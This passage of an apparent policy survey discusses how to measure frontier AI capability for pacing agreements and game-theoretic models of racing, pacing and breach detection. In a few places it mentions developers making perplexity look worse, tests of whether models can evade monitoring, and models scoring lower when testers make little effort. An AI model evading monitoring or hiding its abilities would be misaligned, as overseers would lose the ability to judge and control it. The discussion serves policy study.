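**Training compute.** The operations used in training are easy to define and count, and large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's releases with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some of the year's most advanced models, so a ban on larger runs would have allowed them. Outsiders had assumed much higher figures, which suggests they cannot reliably estimate a particular model's compute.

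An alternative is to limit all the computing that a company spends on making its models more capable, but a company could then relabel its work to avoid the limit. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would hold up against such relabelling and that experts would apply in the same way. They note that simply counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements. This is the equivalent of "no gas". They prefer a more complicated rule because it would leave companies free to spend computing power on safety and to give outsiders access to their models. They accept that its boundaries will be fuzzy, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress.

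**Evaluated capabilities.** Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the danger itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and the developer compares their success rates. Many developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would require stronger precautions.

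The tests may not be good enough for this purpose. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them. Models can also improve until a test no longer measures their progress well. Understanding AI cites MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%, and a limit set at 95% would never take effect.

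*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some upper bound. Failure on a hard test is some evidence of such a bound, but the tests provide none once a model passes all of them. The developer can also influence the result, since a model may score lower if its testers make little effort to bring out its abilities.

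### The case for and against perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a measure that doesn't run out in the same way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss.

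On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, compared with about 47% at 0.76 and about 50% at 0.70.

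The numbers are precise, but they don't show where the danger begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Anyone agreeing to a limit of 0.70 would therefore not know whether the danger begins at that value.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks such as writing code. The scores Faisal reports show how much loss can miss as a result. They come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities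 Index, a measure of overall ability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan's explanation is that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, which a restriction needs.

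In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would escape a cap on perplexity, using 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Given the margin of error, the share of progress that escapes the cap could be anywhere from 35% to 75%. Past data may also understate this share, because companies would put more effort into later training once a cap made it their main way to improve models.

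Kaplan's second objection, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable.

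In a subtler version, a developer could make its model give a probability of only 10^−40 to a token that makes up 0.1% of the test text. Each appearance of the token would add about 92 to the total loss, and together the appearances would raise the average loss by about 0.09. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of 0.78.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data and briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. Deciding what counts as a trick would be harder if a company had an ordinary reason to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

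The remaining objection is that a cap could make development more dangerous. Companies held back in pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a serious argument against a cap on perplexity alone, though Kaplan's company competes with the company that proposed the cap.

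Outsiders can't yet check any of these values. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes, and Anthropic used different data and units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of texts. Ivanov's study supports this view. It compared models from different developers on the same texts, corrected for their different tokens, and found that the kind of text made little difference. But Ivanov could run those models directly, whereas an auditor would need the leading companies' permission to run theirs.

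Such access has limits. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but rivals had to trust them without seeing much of the evidence.

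Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify them. These measures would track the danger better than perplexity does, but they would give the parties more to disagree about. If two developers have a 90% chance of interpreting each of three measures the same way, and the chances are independent, the chance that they agree on all three is only 73%.

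Larsen and colleagues would accept a cap on perplexity despite its faults, because the parties could amend it as they discovered ways around it. They worry more that companies would use the time under the cap to find better training methods, a concern that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes to Anthropic. A company that breached the limit later could apply all of these methods at once, so T, the payoff from breaching alone, rises over time. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the unused methods add more than 1 point to T. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods, which is harder to observe than a finished model.

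The parties must also agree on when the limit ends. Pachocki would keep each limit in place until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. A developer eager to resume may think the milestone has been reached before its rivals do, and the proposal doesn't name anyone to decide whether it has been reached.

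## Slowing down when rivals can watch and respond

In most of the models so far, each party chooses once and cannot react to what the others do. Real developers can follow each other's progress for years and change their plans when a rival stops or presses on. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that watch each other in this way but can never resume work once they have stopped. Their follow-up paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets the firms speed up and slow down whenever they like. In both models, restraint can last without outside enforcement if rivals learn of each other's actions soon enough. But when the firms distrust each other, learning of these actions sooner can also do harm.

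### A ceiling on the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm's technology improves by one unit per unit of time until the firm stops developing it. A firm earns more the better its own technology is, and less the better its rival's is. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster occurs, depends only on the more advanced firm's level of technology. Once both firms have stopped, disaster is no longer possible, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

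Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. If further progress would raise its profits at a rate of 30% per unit of time, it should continue if the hazard is 20% and stop if the hazard is 40%. The hazard rises as the technology advances, so there is a level at which a firm would stop if its rival stopped too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that development never passes this level if each firm immediately sees when the other stops and it is common knowledge that both are rational.

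The proof works backward. Suppose A and B have both reached the ceiling. If A stops, B sees this and is then the only firm still developing, so its best choice is to stop too. A therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. If A continued, the added danger would outweigh the added profit even if B stood still, which B might not do, so A stops. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and follow.

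In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a market. A firm's progress raises the value of its product at rate β whatever its rival does, and γ measures how strongly a lead shifts market share toward the leader. When the firms are level, each can raise its profits at the rate β + γ/2 by moving ahead. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. It catches up with the gain from moving ahead at

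ceiling = (1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀].

Let β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2. Without rivalry (γ = 0), the ceiling is 2.5 × ln 1.5, or about 1.0. With γ = 1, it is 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.5. The probability of a disaster on the way to the ceiling rises from 22% to 78%.

Together, the firms gain nothing from this extra risk, because any market share that one wins, the other loses. If they could commit to stopping at the same time, they would choose a level of about 1.0 even with γ = 1, but they do not stop there in any equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at its starting level, and the more advanced firm always gets at least that far. With γ = 1, the floor is about 1.9. A restriction that set the limit at 1.0 would therefore need penalties or some other support, because each firm would still gain by going further.

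A more dangerous technology has a lower ceiling. If λ₀ doubles to 0.4, the ceiling with γ = 1 falls from 3.5 to 1.7, and the probability of a disaster on the way there falls from 78% to 63%. Each level is more dangerous, but the firms stop so much earlier that the total risk is smaller.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If the news instead takes a random time to arrive, the technology of the firm that stops first stands still while its rival's keeps improving, and the danger continues until the rival finds out and stops too.

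Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler example, in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β (a different use of the letter from the one above). The hazard is a constant λ, which is higher than α, so either firm would stop at once if it knew that the other had. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, and with current profits set to 1, the possible outcomes are worth:

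- 10 to each firm if both stop now;
- 1.18 to each firm if both race forever;
- 0.74 to a firm that stops beside a rival that never does.

Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay before a stop becomes known is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα),

which is 15 units of time with these numbers. Disaster is then certain to come eventually, although both firms would be more than eight times better off if they stopped. Stopping together remains an equilibrium too, so slow detection allows a catastrophe without making it inevitable. If the average delay is shorter than 15, every equilibrium has the firms stop at some point.

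Fifteen units is a very long delay here, since two firms that keep racing have only a 37% chance of surviving a single unit. The firms can tolerate it because a joint stop is worth so much that stopping first is a good gamble, even when the news will probably reach the rival too late. If the firms discounted the future ten times as heavily, a joint stop would be worth 1, an endless race would be worth 0.57, and the longest tolerable delay would be 1.5 units. Impatient firms therefore need much better monitoring, which costs money and requires giving up some secrecy. They may also have less time to act on what they learn as development speeds up.

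Even when detection is fast enough, each firm would rather stop second. A firm that waits until it knows its rival has stopped is never idle while the rival races, and it finishes slightly ahead. Both therefore hold out for the other to go first, in a war of attrition. If the average delay is 0.1, stopping second is worth about 9.5 and stopping first about 8.9. But each unit of time in which both race lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5, so waiting less than a tenth of a unit cancels everything a firm could gain by holding out. This keeps the wait short. In general, with fast monitoring, the expected overshoot of the development ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

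### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. This type resembles the committed racers in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, but here the firms can also learn by watching.

Suppose that the average delay is 2 units and the other numbers are unchanged. If both firms expect a rational rival to stop on a particular date, each can stop on that date or race on until it has proof that the other stopped. Racing on is worth 5.45 against a rival that did stop. The four payoffs are therefore C = 10, T = 5.45, R = 1.18 and S = 0.74, which is an assurance game. The formula for the required confidence gives

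0.44 / (4.55 + 0.44), or about 8.7%.

A firm without such a date can still stop first and hope that its rival will follow when it finds out. Stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it is not, compared with 1.18 for racing, so it is the better choice only if the firm is at least 17.4% sure that its rival is rational. This percentage and the earlier one divide the firm's possible levels of trust in its rival into three ranges.

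| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms stop together, or nobody ever stops |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms can stop together, and an endless race between them becomes less likely as trust rises |

Fudenberg and Koh put a limit on the probability that two rational firms in the top zone still race forever. If each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or not, that probability is at most 4.4%. But a rational firm that faces a committed racer cannot end the danger.

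An announcement can achieve the most in the middle zone. Neither firm trusts the other enough to go first, but each will stop on a given date if it expects a rational rival to do the same. Any date will do if both firms have the same one in mind. A public announcement can supply that date, but naming one achieves nothing below 8.7%.

### How faster news can prevent a stop

Faster detection does not always help. It makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival responds sooner, but it also reduces the loss from racing on until there is proof that the rival has stopped. In the assurance game above, T rises toward C, so a firm needs more confidence before it will stop on the agreed date. When the average delay falls from 2 units to 1.25, the required confidence rises from 8.7% to 10.9%.

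The combined effect can be perverse. Suppose that each firm sees an 8.3% chance that the other is rational:

- If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, waiting for proof is slow and dangerous, and rational firms can stop together.
- If it is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting for proof is tempting enough to ruin the joint stop, but the news is still too slow for either firm to risk going first. Every equilibrium is an endless race.
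- If it is shorter than 0.56 units, going first becomes worthwhile, and the other firm can follow.

In this example, a monitoring system that cut the delay from 3 units to 1 would therefore do harm, but one that cut it to 0.5 would make a stop possible again. Even instant detection doesn't help if the chance of a rational rival is below 4.7%.

With these payoffs, the harm occurs only if each firm puts that chance between about 7% and 12%, which is very deep distrust. But the range depends heavily on how much the firms value the future. If r is 1 instead of 0.1, the range is about 31% to 48%, and rival laboratories or governments could plausibly trust each other no more than that. The result is a reason to avoid monitoring that is only good enough to tempt each side to wait and see. It doesn't apply to firms that are certain of each other's rationality, or to monitoring that reveals a breach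 of a restriction already in force.

### Keeping pace with safety

Most proposed restrictions would slow development or suspend it for a time rather than stop it permanently. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Safety, which might represent research into controlling the technology or society's readiness to deal with it, advances at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level there is a hazard, which may grow as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove this hazard immediately, because the existing technology stays dangerous until safety catches up.

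As before, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare endless racing with a strategy they call pacing. When two pacing firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader holds back unless keeping the lead would be more profitable.

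Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race worth as much as it is under the real, changing one. There are two cut-offs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The lower cut-off is a firm's net loss in growth when both firms slow from racing to pacing. The firm loses (1 − g)α from its own progress but avoids losing (1 − g)β to its rival's extra progress. The higher cut-off is the firm's loss when it slows down alone, which is the full (1 − g)α because its rival keeps racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.0.

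| Effective hazard | Racing in every situation | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | An equilibrium | No equilibrium keeps both firms pacing for good |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above 1.0 | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

Below 0.5, both firms prefer a race to joint pacing, and either can guarantee itself at least the payoff of a race by racing. No threat or promise between them can change that. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both would rather pace, but each does better by racing if the other will race whatever it does. Above 1.0, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is in the lead and level with safety would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never did, because its own speed determines the danger as long as it leads.

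An example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 shows how the middle range works. The leader is exactly level with safety and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader races, it gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profits. Suppose it instead slows to the speed of safety until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again too. The leader has then given up its lead for a brief period of safety, and it gets only 0.3396.

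But if the rival starts pacing when it catches up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. The leader risks losing 0.005 for a chance to gain 0.025, so if these are its only two plans, it should slow down when it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to pace. This modest requirement depends on the leader being able to see what the rival does and resume racing immediately. A leader that had to stop for good would risk far more.

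Firms that are already level can also support pacing with a simple threat. Both pace until one of them races, and after that both race forever. The threat is credible in the middle range, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But it can't extend pacing to hazards below 0.5, where a race is no punishment.

Firms that would willingly accept a restriction at one moment may have no interest in it soon afterward. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the technology is ahead of safety. Two firms that are level with each other will pause to let safety catch up only if the technology is less than about 0.06 ahead, and racing firms open a gap of that size in 0.12 units of time. If the gap is larger, the pause would be so long, and so dangerous while it lasted, that both firms prefer to race. This happens even under the pacing strategy, in which firms race when safety is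 too far behind.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then well above both. Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as the gap widens, since patient firms give more weight to dangers that come later in a race.

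### Capability that rivals cannot see

Companies often use a new AI model internally before they release it, and competitors may know little about it during that time. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new level of capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed lag.

A firm that breaches can race during the lag while its rival, having seen nothing wrong, continues to pace. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it keeps for the rest of the race. In the middle range, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum. The table gives this maximum for several constant hazards, with the same values of α, β, g and r as before. It also shows how much the lead raises the breaching firm's profits compared with a level race.

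| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Extra profit from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |

At a hazard of 0.6, both firms are only slightly better off pacing than racing, so the prospect of earning 4% more is enough to make one breach. At 0.9, the gain has to be much larger to cause a breach. Below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag. Once the effective hazard reaches 1.0, the danger alone deters a breach, so pacing holds at any lag.

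If the profits of two racing firms would double every year, the longest tolerable lag would be about a month and a half at a hazard of 0.6 and ten and a half months at 0.9. These figures should not guide policy, because the same conversion implies that a firm values a dollar of profit next year at only an eighth of a dollar today. They do show how sharply the tolerable lag can rise with the hazard.

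Pacing is never the only possible outcome in this version of the model. Two firms that start level may also race, whatever the lag and however high the hazard, because neither can make the world safer by slowing down alone. If one slowed down, its rival would take the lead and create the same danger.

More of AI development may become hidden from outsiders. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected a public release. One of them called internal-only use a big risk factor because it leaves outsiders with less information. Companies might also release weaker versions and keep the full model for themselves, so rivals would learn little from the public version. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About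 Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators also cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them. Regulators need this information to oversee the systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

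Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest using an outside evaluator that works inside the company, such as METR, which has already studied Anthropic's research. Firms have a selfish reason to agree, because in the middle range both earn more by pacing than by racing, and an evaluator can shorten the lag enough to make pacing possible. The evaluator would have to report promptly to the rival, or to someone the rival trusts, but would not need to reveal how the firm's AI models work. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the evaluator's reports are complete and accurate. A company that can remove the most informative evidence from a report keeps some of its secrecy.

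In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. In Gan's model, none could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real publication falls short of this because it comes late, companies hold some work back, and foreign rivals can read the findings too.

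### Two firms, a known danger and only profits at stake

Assuming there are only two firms probably makes restraint look easier than it is. Gan models three laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to research, so they can't respond to each other over time as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch that period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If only one laboratory slows to the speed set by the rule, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder.

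Trust is also harder to establish in a larger group, where a single committed racer may be enough to prevent it. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms, but only if the danger depends on the leader alone. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if firms close behind the leader add to the danger, a firm that stops might encourage the others to race for longer, because the race would be a little safer without it.

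In both papers, the firms may not know when the technology would cause a disaster, but they agree on the odds. In the September model they also know how fast safety is advancing, which is at least as hard to judge. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.7. A firm that believes g is 0.5 puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.0, and would be willing to pace if its rival is too. A firm that believes g is 0.2 puts them at 0.8 and 1.6, and would rather race. If each firm has to guess the other's estimate, they face the same kind of small doubts that undo coordination in a global game.

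A regulator would face the same uncertainty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines proposals to guarantee limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how long development is delayed. Nobody can guarantee both without knowing the lowest rate at which safety research might produce results, so a regulator who doesn't know that rate has to be willing to relax one of the limits.

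The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh show what changes if the technology stays as dangerous as it was when the firms stopped. Stopping then prevents only a further increase in the hazard, so two level firms reach the ceiling when the rate at which progress would raise their profits is no higher than

λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising. In the market example, the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, so this expression can never exceed 0.4. With γ = 1, the gain from moving ahead is 0.8, and the ceiling disappears. A technology that is already very dangerous but not getting much worse may not deter anyone, because firms that could lose everything at any moment have little future left to protect. This is a serious limitation for AI, since models that companies have already built can still be stolen,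 misused or lost control of. The September model does let existing technology remain dangerous, but it assumes that safety will eventually catch up.

The people who run firms may also not act as rationally as the model assumes. The proof of the ceiling requires each firm to be sure that the other will reason its way to the same stopping point. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players responded to their opponents, as they must for any threat of retaliation to work, but early unsafe choices also tended to persist on their own. A firm that has been racing for years may not stop when it would be rational to do so.

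In these models, firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Joint restraint should therefore appeal more to governments like those in Roussel and colleagues' model, for which a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race, than to these firms. But greater concern would not by itself end a race between evenly matched rivals, because a firm that slows down alone leaves the danger unchanged, as in Tan's model.

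Firms that care only about profits may also cooperate in unsafe ways. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the firms are patient enough, both can earn more than they would by pacing. They do this by taking turns, with one racing ahead of safety while the other waits. The arrangement is an equilibrium because a breach would set off an endless race. Everyone else would bear the risk without a share of the profits.

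## Detecting a breach in time to answer it

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing firms keep in step partly because a breach would start an endless race. The same threat can sustain compliance even in a prisoner's dilemma. It works only if the other parties find out about a breach soon enough and are then willing to race.

### The threat of a renewed race

Suppose two developers have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 5, 2 and 0, and choose each month whether to comply. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, complying until someone breaches and then racing forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. This weight is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon. A developer that values next month's payoff at 98% of this month's, and sees a 3% chance that the contest will end first,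 has a δ of about 0.95.

A developer that always complies gets C every month. One that breaches gets T this month and R in every later month. This month carries a share 1 − δ of the total weight and all the later months together carry δ, so complying is at least as good if

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR,

which can be rearranged as

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The top of the fraction is what a developer gains by breaching while the other complies, and the bottom is what it loses each month once the other responds. With payoffs of 4, 5 and 2, the fraction is 1/3, so a δ of 0.95 is easily enough. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2004) gets 1/2 from payoffs of 2, 3 and 1.

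Even a temporary race can deter a breach. If the developers raced for only one month after a breach and then went back to complying, the breacher would gain 1 point and lose 2 a month later. This would deter it if δ is at least 1/2. With a two-month race, a δ of 0.37 is enough.

The threat fails if everyone knows when the game will end. A breach in the last month can't be punished later, so both developers breach then. Because they will do so whatever happened earlier, the threat is also empty in the month before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first month. A restriction with a fixed end date could unravel in this way if the parties expected no further dealings with each other. The risk is smaller if they expect to deal with each other again, or if the restriction lasts until an event whose date nobody knows.

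### How slow detection weakens the threat

If a breach takes k months to come to light, the breacher gets T for k months before the race begins. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The developers in the example can tolerate a delay of 21 months if δ is 0.95, but only 10 months if δ is 0.9.

Even when this condition holds, racing forever remains an equilibrium, because no developer gains by complying while its rival always breaches. If each developer chooses between grim trigger and always breaching, the long-run payoffs form an assurance game, so its choice again depends on how confident it is that the other will choose grim trigger. The table shows these payoffs for a δ of 0.95, with C still at 4 and R at 2.

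| Months until detection | Breaching alone | Complying alone | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.90 | 5% |
| 6 | 2.79 | 1.47 | 31% |
| 12 | 3.38 | 1.08 | 60% |
| 18 | 3.81 | 0.79 | 86% |
| 24 | 4.12 | 0.58 | no level is enough |

Slow detection therefore does harm long before it makes compliance impossible. *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, Bruttel's experimental study of cartels (firms that secretly agree to keep prices high), reports evidence that pairs of sellers find collusion harder to sustain when the minimum δ is higher. Standard theory implies that the size of the margin doesn't matter once δ is above the minimum. A smaller margin usually means that each side needs more confidence in the other, which may help explain the result.

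Economists have studied these problems mostly in cartels, whose members also promise restraint and are tempted to break the promise. *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags* (Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita, 2013) calculates the minimum discount factor, δ, for firms that agree to limit their output and punish a breach severely for one period. For two firms, this minimum rises from 0.46 to 0.77 as the detection lag grows from one period to seven. With a seven-period lag, five firms need a δ of at least 0.99, and six cannot sustain the agreement.

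### When the alarm may be false

So far, an alarm has always meant that someone breached. In Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), cartel members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a member overproduces but also if demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

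In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, and everyone knows it. When the price falls below the trigger, the firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they let low prices pass, each firm could overproduce without consequences, and the agreement would collapse. In one of Green and Porter's examples, a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks, so the firms start about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

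The same arithmetic applies to a restriction. Suppose δ is 0.95, the payoffs are as before, and an alarm sets off an endless race. If alarms are never false, complying is worth 4, and a 2.6% chance of an alarm in the month of a breach is enough to deter one. If there is also a 2% chance of a false alarm every month, complying is worth only 3.45, and the chance of detecting a breach that month has to be at least 5.6%. Limiting the race to a year raises the value of complying to 3.70, but because the punishment is milder, the chance of detection has to be at least 8.7%. When a race could itself be catastrophic, there is a strong case for a short, limited response, provided the monitoring is good enough for it to deter a breach.

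The firms in Green and Porter's model also need a signal that all of them can see, so that they agree on whether a price war is under way. A secret intelligence report would not be such a signal. If only A's spies have seen signs of a breach and A resumes development, B sees A break the agreement for no apparent reason. The signal that ends a restriction should therefore be common knowledge, like the announcement that began it.

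The model fits governments less well than firms. A cartel can treat a price war as a routine expense, but a government would find it hard to justify restarting a dangerous race over something everyone believes was an accident. If it wouldn't restart the race, its rivals can discount its threat to do so.

### A response window that shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their most advanced AI while they continue safety research. One is six months ahead of the other, and each can advance in secret. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause (C), 3.2 if it alone advances (T), 1.0 if both advance (R) and 0.6 if it alone pauses (S), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Gan derives these payoffs from assumptions about what the countries value and what they risk, including a probability of catastrophe of 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances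 and 40% if both do.

The countries choose only once, so there are no later rounds in which to punish a breach. The punishment has to come during the response window, the time between the start of a secret breach and the point at which answering it no longer helps. If monitors report a breach within the window, the other country can restart, and both get R. If they report it later, or never, the breacher gets T. Let q be the probability of a timely report. Breaching is not worthwhile if

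C ≥ (1 − q)T + qR, or q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

This is the same ratio as in the repeated game, with the chance of a timely response in place of the weight on the months after discovery. Here the ratio is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. Monitors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a breach. But a country that breached anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

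In the model, more monitoring means that reports of a breach arrive at a higher average rate, m per month. Two limits apply to m. It must be high enough to give a 32% chance of a report within the window, which works out as

m ≥ 0.383 / window in months,

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (T − R) / (C − R). It must also be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Each pays 27m and gains C − R = 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will agree to an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months long. If it is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth.

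At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, so its rival has 12 months to respond. This window shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a secret project that starts later has more of it to use and can catch up faster.

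| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

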